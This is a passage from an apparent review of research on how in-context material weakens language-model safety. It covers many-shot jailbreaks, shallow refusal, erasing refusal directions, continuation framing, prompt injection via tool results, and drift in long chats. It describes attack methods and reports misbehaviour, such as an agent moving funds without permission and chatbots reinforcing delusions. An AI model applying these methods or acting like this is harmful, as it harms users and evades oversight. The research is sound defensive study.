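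Dividing by N causes another difficulty. The average gradient of 16 similar examples is about the same as the gradient of one, so with a fixed η the formula predicts about the same drift after one demonstration as after 16, but the measured drift grew with each increase in N. The formula could match this if η rose with N, but the derivation does not explain why it would. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation leaves out details of the architecture, how the model selects its output, and how each developer trained it. Implicit fine-tuning is best treated as an analogy that predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

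Actual fine-tuning on harmful examples can make a model unsafe within a few gradient steps. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained a small Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The share of harmful answers on their test rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four gradient steps and 87.9% after six. They attribute this speed to safety tuning having changed only a small part of the model's behaviour.

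### Safety tuning a few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues compared safety-tuned models with the pretrained models they were built from. They gave both the same harmful requests and harmful answers, and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They call this *shallow* safety alignment because tuning had mostly taught the model to open with a refusal and had hardly changed how it would continue a harmful answer.

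The researchers then tested how much a model's safety depends on the first words of its answer. The tuned Llama 2 model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its answers to harmful requests. The pretrained version gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". In a pretrained Gemma model, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither pretrained model had received safety tuning, but both had presumably read enough text to learn that an apology rarely precedes instructions for a crime. When the researchers instead supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

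Training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers rarely start with harmful instructions and then refuse, so the training data contains few examples of recovery. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals rarely produces a harmful opening, so it rarely receives a penalty for continuing one. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, it differed from the pretrained model on later tokens too, and it often resisted attacks better.

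Shallow tuning could also explain why many-shot attacks need no special wording. Every demonstration shows an assistant turn that opens with compliance, and the attack only has to make a similar opening more likely in the next answer. However, Qi and colleagues did not test many-shot attacks, and shallowness alone does not predict how many demonstrations an attacker would need. Their measurements are from small models of 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned. It proposes training the model to assess each request and reach an explicit decision before answering. With this training, the difference from an untuned model spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision, and then fades, so safety is still concentrated early in the response.

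Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a similar concentration in the activations. They took a model's average activations on harmful instructions and subtracted its average on harmless ones, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

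A simple edit to the weights permanently erases the direction. After this edit, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 84% of harmful requests on a standard test. The smallest Llama 2 model complied with 80% without a system prompt, but only 23% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. So at least in this model, context can restore much of the refusal behaviour that the edit removed.

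Later work has found a more complicated structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals for safety and refusals of unclear requests. Each set had a distinct direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. Under some jailbreaks, a model complied with a request while still representing it as harmful.

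When a request drifts into the harmless region of Chen and colleagues' two-dimensional map, the model may no longer represent it as harmful, or may still represent it as harmful but not refuse. The map cannot distinguish these cases because harmfulness and refusal occur together in the requests it was fitted to. A monitor that reads harmfulness from the activations would work only if the model still represents the request as harmful.

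### How the explanations fit together

Most of these findings are compatible because they describe the same process at different levels. The belief formula relates the number of demonstrations to the model's answers. Activation drift may be how the model carries the accumulated evidence internally, and shallow tuning helps explain why the starting point b is so easy to overcome. The steering experiments connect these levels. Bigelow et al. and Arditi et al. both built their vectors by subtracting average activations, and Bigelow et al. found that adding such a vector changed the prior odds.

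In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) extended this link to ordinary prose. They gave a model stories one sentence at a time and asked it after each sentence to rate emotions such as happiness and sadness from 0 to 10. A linear formula could predict the ratings from activations recorded while the model read only the story, and steering the activations changed the ratings. But the ratings rose and fell with the plot, because the amount of evidence varies greatly between passages. The smooth curve for lists of uniform demonstrations is therefore unlikely to apply directly to a real conversation.

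Researchers disagree more seriously about whether the model infers anything at all. It might instead use *induction circuits*, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues investigated this in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), using the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They arranged 16 nouns in a grid or a ring and generated long sequences by stepping at random between neighbouring words. The model had to predict a valid next word, which it could do by copying earlier steps or by working out the overall layout.

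When the researchers mixed sequences from the grid and the ring in equal parts, both layouts appeared in the activations, in separate subspaces. Pure copying should have produced a single blend. Adding a "grid minus ring" vector during ring sequences recovered about 45% of the difference between the model's grid and ring predictions, while random vectors had almost no effect. The vector worked much less well for steps the model had not seen in the sequence, which suggests that copying matters too.

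In another test, the researchers transplanted late-stage activations from a grid sequence into a ring sequence, which transferred almost the entire preference for the grid. This result is less informative because late activations already contain most of the model's finished prediction. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying work together. Their task has no harmful content, but in a many-shot attack, a model could both infer a persona from the demonstrations and copy their repeated compliant format.

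None of the formulas is complete. Neither the belief formula nor the averaged gradient accounts for the order of the examples. Yet when Chen and colleagues added a single refusal to the prompt as a defence, it worked far better at the end than at the start.

### Learned or elicited

The demonstrations in a many-shot attack answer questions other than the final one, so the substance of the final answer has to come from the model's weights. This is a strong reason to think the attack elicits harmful behaviour rather than teaching it. The results on shallow tuning also support this. The pretrained models that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to most requests before any tuning, and Arditi and colleagues restored compliance without showing the models any harmful answers.

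Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian formula to the pretrained and tuned versions of the small Llama 3.1, using harmful requests and questions about harmful personas. Tuning had lowered the prior probability of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough demonstrations the fitted probability still rose to its maximum. They conclude that tuning made the behaviours less likely at the start but no harder to bring out in context. The unchanged exponent that Anil and colleagues found in Claude 2.0 is consistent with this conclusion.

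The right training can change more than a model's prior. In their artificial models, Arora and colleagues found that small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, and that larger models needed more of it before the prior shifted. Direct preference optimisation also changed what the models had learned about each task, including the one it was supposed to favour. Further evidence comes from Ackerman and Panickssery, who used training to flatten the many-shot curve.

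A model can also learn something new from its context. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 financial sentences with their sentiment labels systematically swapped, like the reversed scores in the restaurant example. The model learned the new rule but needed substantially more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona. The belief formula fitted this case almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96, so one cannot tell from a good fit whether a behaviour was already in the weights. An attacker could in principle use the same ability to teach the model a private code in which harmless words stand for harmful ones. A tester who did not know the code would have no reason to try it, even though the harmful knowledge was already in the weights.

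## What a model infers from the examples it reads

Most of the many-shot experiments filled the context with one kind of example, a harmful request with a compliant answer. From these examples, the model could infer either that the assistant answers harmful requests or that it answers every request. Real contexts are more mixed, and the same text can lead a model to different conclusions depending on the surrounding text, its position, its layout and its apparent author.

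### Harmful and harmless compliance

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed harmful demonstrations like these with *benign* ones, which pair a harmless request with a helpful answer. They compared three hypotheses about what makes a model comply with a new harmful request:

- **Total count.** The model learns that the assistant complies, so only the total number of demonstrations matters.
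- **Harmful count.** Only harmful demonstrations matter. The model already answers harmless requests, so further examples of this add no information.
- **Joint count.** Both kinds matter, though not equally. Benign demonstrations might increase harmful compliance (*amplification*) or reduce it (*dilution*).

The researchers tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, presenting the demonstrations as earlier turns of the conversation. They used a classifier to identify refusals and counted every other answer as compliance, however useful it was.

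The researchers first fixed the total at between 4 and 128 demonstrations and varied the harmful share from none to all. Under the total-count hypothesis, compliance should stay the same as that share changes. In Llama, Gemma and Olmo, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, compliance barely changed with the mixture. The small differences disappeared when the benign examples were harmless rewrites of the harmful ones, such as instructions for building a PC instead of a bomb. In the other three models, compliance still depended on whether the examples were harmful or benign, so wording and length cannot explain their results.

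To choose between the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel kept the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added benign ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ · log(H + 1) + β₂ · log(B + 1)

H and B are the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations, and the odds are the probability of compliance divided by the probability of refusal. Benign demonstrations lower the odds if β₂ is negative (dilution), raise them if it is positive (amplification), and have no effect if it is zero. Adding B benign demonstrations multiplies the odds by (B + 1)^β₂, which gives the last column of the table.

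| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Change in odds from 31 benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 22.4% | −0.201 | −50% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 33.8% | −0.178 | −46% |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | −4% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 10.3% | +0.032 | +12% |

Dilution in Gemma and Llama is substantial, since halving the odds would lower a 60% compliance rate to about 43%. With one mixture of 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations in random order, Llama complied with 15.8% of harmful requests, less than half its rate with no demonstrations. The amplification in GPT-OSS is too small to matter much in practice.

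Dai and Patel suggest that benign examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. This fits the belief formula of Bigelow and colleagues if the usual assistant persona predicts ordinary helpful answers slightly better than a harmful persona does, because each such answer is then weak evidence against the harmful persona. Distance from the final request cannot explain the dilution, because the benign demonstrations came first in these tests and the harmful ones stayed next to the request.

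Kim and colleagues found no such protection in their Llama models. Harmless question-and-answer pairs produced at least as much compliance as harmful ones, and repeating a single harmless pair many times also produced compliance. Harmless pairs matched or exceeded harmful ones in shorter prompts too, so length alone does not explain why the studies disagree. The jailbreak system prompt in these tests is a more likely reason. Once a prompt has assigned the model a harmful role, answers to harmless questions may no longer be evidence that it is acting as the usual assistant. Neither study tested this explanation, and it would be premature to rely on harmless padding as a defence.

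Training can change which examples count as evidence. Dai and Patel repeated the experiment on earlier versions of Olmo. After supervised fine-tuning alone, β₂ was +0.092, so 31 benign demonstrations would raise the odds of harmful compliance by more than a third. It was −0.011 after direct preference optimisation and −0.012 after the final reinforcement learning, neither significantly different from zero. Apparently, refusal still depended on general cooperativeness after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training removed that dependence. These results come from one family of models and do not show what changed internally.

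### Order and format

The regression counts examples but ignores their order, which mattered in all three susceptible models. With 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last. Moving them to the start lowered it by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in Olmo. Moving them to the middle had about the same effect, which suggests that an attack mainly needs some harmful examples close to the final request. Strict ordering mattered less when a larger share of the demonstrations was harmful. With 48 harmful demonstrations out of 64, Gemma complied slightly more often when the two kinds alternated (72.5%) than when the harmful ones came last (68.3%).

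Dai and Patel also opened every demonstrated answer with the same stock phrase to see whether the models would copy it. Llama put the neutral label "Answer:" on 86.9% of its refusals, so it copied the demonstrations' format even when it refused. Gemma almost never used a demonstrated phrase when it refused. When the phrase was a cheerful offer to help, Gemma copied it in 52.1% of its compliant answers and 0.1% of its refusals.

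That cheerful opening also affected compliance, raising it by 9 to 16 points in Llama and Olmo but lowering it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. The increase is what one would expect if refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer. In Gemma, the phrase may resemble known jailbreaks closely enough to trigger refusals, or it may disrupt the way the model normally words a compliant answer.

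### Narrow advice with broad effects

In all of these experiments, the final request was itself harmful. *In-context emergent misalignment* is a different failure, in which a model reads a few harmful examples on a narrow subject and then gives harmful answers to innocent questions on other subjects. Researchers first found emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Afonin and colleagues with showing that examples in the context can also cause it. According to that paper, Afonin and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

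Liu and colleagues noticed that the earlier prompts both exposed the model to harmful text and ended with an empty assistant turn that invited it to continue the pattern. To separate the two, they used eight answers containing reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. In one version, each answer followed its original question as a demonstration, and the prompt ended with an empty assistant turn. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word, without the questions, as excerpts from documents to consult.

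The team then put 64 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, one at a time, and repeated the experiment with ten different sets of eight answers in each domain. Claude Opus 4.8 rated every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

After the financial demonstrations, 30.6% of responses were misaligned, compared with 0.6% after the same text in documents. For sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. In both domains, all ten sets produced a higher rate after demonstrations than after documents, by 11 to 44 points. One pair of responses answered a question about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. After the documents, it said that loneliness was normal and suggested learning some basic phrases.

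Some of the 64 questions touched on money or danger, where reckless advice might carry over directly, so Liu and colleagues removed every question related to finance, physical risk, medicine, crime or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35, finance demonstrations still produced misaligned responses 28.6% of the time and sports demonstrations 31.4%, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% for documents. Human raters who did not know which version they were reading confirmed the main result on a sample of the responses. The gap was larger, at 51 to 68 percentage points, on 35 new questions in four different layouts. Those questions came from a collection designed to bring out bad traits, so these figures are not estimates of how often the problem would occur in ordinary use.

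*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of emergent misalignment in training that also fits this result. It proposes that training on a response makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Unprompted insecure code suggests malice or incompetence, but if the user asked for insecure code, the same code suggests only obedience, and training on it no longer causes broad misalignment. Similarly, reckless advice is evidence about the assistant when it appears in an assistant's turn, but about the writer of a document when it is quoted from one. Character may not be the whole explanation, however. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that changing only the format of the content used in fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average.

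### Behaviour to continue

*Continuation framing* means presenting text as behaviour for the model to carry on, instead of evidence for it to consult. Liu and colleagues used one set of financial answers to test which prompt features create this framing. A question-and-answer layout alone did not create it. When a label described the pairs as examples of what to avoid, Gemini gave no misaligned responses. The rate of misaligned responses was 3.9% with a log of an assistant's past answers, and rose to 52.3% when the prompt also asked the model to continue in the same style. With that request added, even the documents led to a rate of 68.0%.

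The team then varied the framing and the content independently. They wrote safe versions of the harmful documents, matched in length to within two words, and presented both kinds with and without the instruction to continue. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses to the 35 unrelated questions.

| Content of the documents | Framing | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Neutral | 0.0 | 1.4 |
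| Harmful | Continue | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Safe | Neutral | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Safe | Continue | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Broad misalignment therefore required both harmful content and an invitation to continue it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would also produce this pattern, since a model that obeys an instruction to adopt a reckless or careful style will answer in that style. In a related test, a written description of a misaligned persona, without any examples, made 68.8% of finance responses misaligned.

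The instruction-following explanation is most convincing where the prompt contains an explicit instruction. The original gaps of 30.0 and 31.6 points arose without one, although a row of examples followed by an empty turn is arguably an implicit instruction. The harm to the user is the same whether or not the model is following an instruction, but the distinction matters more to developers. They may be able to train a model to ignore such instructions, or to override them with a system message, which worked in the team's own tests.

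Liu and colleagues also looked for an internal cause in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. They found a direction in the activations that tracked the combination of harmful content and continuation framing. Steering the model along this direction did not cause misalignment; the misalignment rate was 9.4% with steering and 20.3% without it. There is therefore no evidence that the direction produces the behaviour.

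### Models that showed no effect

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned responses in either format, whether the examples contained financial advice or false statements about the world. The test had only 16 questions and 32 responses in each condition. That was enough to detect an effect as large as Gemini's, which reached 40.6% in the same test, but not to rule out a rare one. Zero failures in 32 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

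Other models fell in between. In larger tests, Grok 4.1 had gaps of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for false statements. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a gap of 6.2 points for false statements and almost none for finance. In open Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, demonstrations had no consistent advantage over documents, even with 128 examples in the prompt. Most of these models refused to continue the pattern or became incoherent.

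Even in Gemini, more examples did not always make the effect stronger. With financial advice, misalignment was about 40% after two, four or eight demonstrations, 27.4% after 16, and 7.8% after 64, the opposite of the trend in the many-shot attacks. Gemini refused more often in the longer contexts, perhaps because a long run of reckless advice is easier to recognise as a problem. But Liu and colleagues used only one collection of examples for this test, so they cannot separate the effect of the number of examples from that of the particular examples or the length of the prompt. The effect of false statements did not decline in the same way. It rose from 3.3% after two demonstrations to 16.1% after four, then stayed between about 9% and 17%.

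Given these differences, in-context emergent misalignment is a weakness of particular models under particular conditions, so a tester has to measure it separately for each model. A tester who used only very long prompts could have missed most of the effect in Gemini.

### The apparent author

Products label each part of the context with its source, such as the user, the assistant or a tool. Liu and colleagues tested whether these labels matter by placing the same harmful answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the results of tool calls. The final message was neutral or asked the model to continue the preceding pattern. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses.

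| Model and advice | Assistant history, neutral | Assistant history, continue | Tool history, neutral | Tool history, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

An assistant history alone had little effect on either model. When told to continue, Gemini followed harmful text from both sources, but Grok followed it mainly when it appeared to be the assistant's own. In Grok, the sources differed by 34.3 points for finance and 17.1 for sports. These differences are large but uncertain, since neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Tool calls also change the structure of the conversation, so the label may not be the only cause.

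Other models do not reliably use the labels to identify who wrote a text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a text's perceived source from a model's activations. They trained them on ordinary web text, with identical passages under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled real user messages as tool results. In four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifiers still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text was the user's and less than 20% that it was a tool's, so the text's style outweighed its label. If Gemini works in a similar way, assistant-like advice in a tool result would affect it much as its own words do, although Ye and colleagues did not test Gemini or Grok.

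A model may also recognise that somebody else wrote the turns attributed to it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into a model's side of the conversation that contradicted its usual preferences on trivial matters, such as a preference for independent games over blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned text it had written. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. Across models, how often a model detected insertions was almost uncorrelated with how often it resisted them, so a model that fails to notice a forged turn may still decline to follow it.

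Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the histories that contained seriously misaligned actions. This figure is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues had no comparable histories that the model had written itself. The model might have disowned any misconduct, even its own. In a separate test on programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work, so a model's denial of authorship can be badly wrong.

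### Documents, tool results and past turns together

Many products use *retrieval*, in which a search system finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the context. Liu and colleagues built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe passages about finance and sports, and retrieved eight for each question. Harmful passages made up 26% of those retrieved for finance and 46% for sports. When the researchers presented the retrieved passages to Gemini as evidence, 1.0% of its answers on finance and 2.6% on sports were unsafe. When they told it to follow the behaviour in the same passages, 18.8% of its answers on finance and 54.5% on sports were unsafe.

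These answers were on the same subjects as the passages. The evidence that the effect extends to other subjects is weaker. On the 64 broad questions, the financial passages produced 4.5% misaligned responses under continuation framing and none under neutral framing, but the difference was not significant after correction. Sports passages produced 50%, but only 22 responses were scored. Retrieving bad advice can clearly lead a model to give bad advice on the same subject, and it may occasionally affect answers on other subjects.

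Neutral framing also does not protect against a harmful question whose answer is in the documents. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, random safe documents, documents on the same subject, or a set that included the answer. All the documents came from Wikipedia. When the documents included the answer, correct responses rose from 6.4% to 41.3% in Llama 3.1 and from 15.9% to 82.9% in Qwen 2.5. The documents could have this effect without changing the model's apparent character, because they supplied information it might otherwise lack or withhold.

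The effect of safe documents is less clear. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that a small Llama 3 model gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with safe retrieved documents, compared with 0.3% without retrieval. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that documents on the same subject, but without the answer, made Qwen noticeably less safe and Phi slightly less safe, while the other three models were as safe as usual or safer. Every model was safest with random documents, which is evidence against the idea that extra text alone weakens refusal, at least at these lengths. Some of that safety may be superficial, since a model can fail to answer simply because the documents do not contain the answer.

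Labels and framing are worth preserving when a developer combines these sources, even though models use them imperfectly. Liu and colleagues warn against merging tool results and assistant messages into undifferentiated text, which would remove the distinction that seemed to protect Grok. Compaction could cause the same problem if a summary records a web page's recommendation as the agent's own plan. Replayed transcripts also need care, particularly when they end with an open assistant turn, because a model can treat even a transcript saved as a record of past mistakes as a pattern to continue.

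## Drift in long conversations and long tasks without an attacker

*Behavioural drift* is a gradual departure from a model's tested behaviour as a conversation or task grows longer. It can happen without anyone planting harmful examples. When a user confides in a chatbot for weeks, or an agent works on a task for hours, the context fills with ordinary messages, tool results and the model's own earlier replies. These can have some of the same effects as an attacker's demonstrations.

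### The feedback loop

At each turn, the model writes a reply based on its context. The product adds the reply to the context, along with whatever comes back, and the model writes its next reply from the longer text. If c(t) is the context at turn t, y(t) is the reply and x(t) is what comes back, then:

y(t) ~ p(y | c(t), θ)

c(t+1) = c(t) + y(t) + x(t)

The first line means that the model samples its reply from a probability distribution, and the plus signs in the second line join text end to end. The weights θ never change, but each reply can affect all later ones, directly by staying in the context and indirectly by influencing x(t). If a chatbot tells a user that a coincidence is meaningful, the user may report another coincidence in the next message. For an agent, x(t) is often a tool result, and the agent's last action may have changed the file, account or website that the tool reads.

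*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes *in-context reward hacking*, in which a model gets better at an objective over repeated rounds of feedback but causes harmful side effects. In one example, an agent writes social media posts, sees which ones attract the most engagement, and revises them. Over successive rounds, the posts become more engaging and also more toxic. In another, an agent tries to pay a bill, gets an error because the account doesn't have enough money, and moves funds from a different account without permission. Neither agent has read an example of misconduct. The feedback rewards progress on the stated goal but leaves out something the user cares about. A test that stops after one round would miss these side effects.

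Conversations with people contain a similar loop. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who had shown delusional thinking in their chats. They fitted a statistical model in which each side's influence on the other builds up and then decays. A version with influence in both directions fitted much better than one in which the human was the main driver. Users had a strong but short-lived influence on the chatbots, while the chatbots' influence on users lasted longer. The chatbots' earlier outputs also had a strong, stable influence on their later ones, which tended to prolong the delusions. The loop would produce this pattern, but the data are observational and come from people who were already in trouble, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary conversations go the same way.

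### Three causes that look alike

A long interaction can fail for three reasons. The model may learn from the context, so that earlier text makes a harmful reply a likely continuation. It may lose track of earlier instructions, even if nothing in between encourages harm. Or it may have more chances to fail, even if its behaviour doesn't change.

Attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, helps explain why models lose track of instructions. It divides a fixed total weight among the tokens in the context. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 500-token system prompt would receive half of the total in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 50,000. Real models concentrate their attention on the tokens that seem relevant, but more tokens still compete with the system prompt for attention as the context grows.

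Longer conversations and tasks are more likely to include a harmful reply, even if the risk per reply stays constant. If each reply has an independent probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply in n is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, this is about 1% after 10 replies, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000.

| Cause | What happens as the interaction grows | How a tester could isolate it |
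|---|---|---|
| Learning from the context | The risk per reply rises or falls depending on what the earlier text contains | Compare histories of equal length with different content |
| Losing track of instructions | The risk per reply rises even if the earlier text is harmless | Add neutral text, then see whether repeating the instruction restores the behaviour |
| More chances to fail | The risk per reply stays the same while the total risk rises | Measure failures per reply instead of per conversation |

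Few studies run all of these comparisons, and the three causes can operate together.

### Answers and actions that change with reading and debate

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to do, and then asked the same question again. They use "belief" to mean only the answer a model gives. They also recorded how the models behaved on tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side, such as picking a vegan restaurant.

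In the activities meant to change the model's position, two models debated 30 safety requests and 30 moral dilemmas, or one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In others, which had no persuasive purpose, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them online, and answered 51 political survey questions before and after. The table gives the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

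| Model | Answers after debate | Actions after debate | Answers after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |

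Online research changed fewer answers, between 1.7% and 10.8%, probably because the research agents kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. Persuasion had the largest effect on GPT-5, which changed 72.7% of its answers when the other model supplied relevant facts. In a closer look at GPT-5 and Claude, stated answers changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew. Asking the models only for their opinions after a short exchange would have missed much of the later change in their actions.

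These figures include changes in both directions, so they do not measure a loss of safety. In each safety debate, one model began by accepting the request and the other by refusing it, and Geng and colleagues note that Claude's refusals often helped convince its opponent that a request was harmful. Some of the political changes also cancelled out. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading, but its net movement was only 7.2 percentage points towards conservatism after conservative texts and 1.4 points towards progressivism after progressive ones. Some of the remaining changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

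Geng and colleagues also tested whether particular facts in the texts caused the shifts. On ten selected survey topics, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading three conservative texts. It still changed 90% when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each topic, so they attributed the shift mainly to the broader framing. However, Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when it read only those 200 sentences. The relevant passages were therefore enough to shift this model's answers, but they weren't necessary.

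### Drift away from the assistant character

A model's opinions can change while its character stays the same. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured character in three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its average activations in each. They subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour to get a direction they call the *Assistant Axis*. A reply's position along this axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its state when it acts as its usual assistant.

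The team then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their default character during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever AI played the user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model in its default character. Emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away from that character.

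"Drift" may be a misleading word for some of this. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. The smooth decline in their averages could come largely from users' messages becoming more emotional or philosophical, while the model responds afresh to each one. A feedback loop is still possible, because users' messages depend on the conversation so far.

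A model can also drift back toward its normal behavior. In one case study, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it consistently gave unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, Qwen's activations returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

Lu and colleagues had a model answer an unrelated first question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The model tended to give more harmful answers when its first reply was further from the assistant end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, which account for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to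 harm, so moving away from the default looks more like losing a protection than entering a harmful state.

This experiment used assigned roles, and the evidence that natural drift leads to harm comes from a few case studies with simulated users. In one, Qwen said a user was "touching the edges of something real" even though the user's family was worried. In another, Llama began cautiously, later claimed a special relationship with the user, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed these conversations while keeping the activations within their normal range, the models replied more appropriately, which suggests that the internal shift contributed to the harm. None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning.

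### Delusions and crises in long chats

OpenAI described the same problem in ChatGPT. It published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), the company said that its safeguards worked in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support* quotes the company's warning that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

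OpenAI has since reported improvements. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reported OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability in longer, more difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further changes for cases where signs of risk emerge gradually.

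Independent tests still find an effect of length. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 589 stretches of real conversation, most of them with GPT-4o, from 18 people who reported psychological harm. It gives each model the transcript up to one of the user's messages and collects the next reply. It never adds that reply to the transcript, so every model faces the same history. This removes the feedback loop and isolates the effect of what the model has read.

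Most of the histories contained up to 20 messages. When the researchers added the 350 messages that came before, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. More chances to fail cannot explain this increase, because the researchers scored the same number of replies per history at each length.

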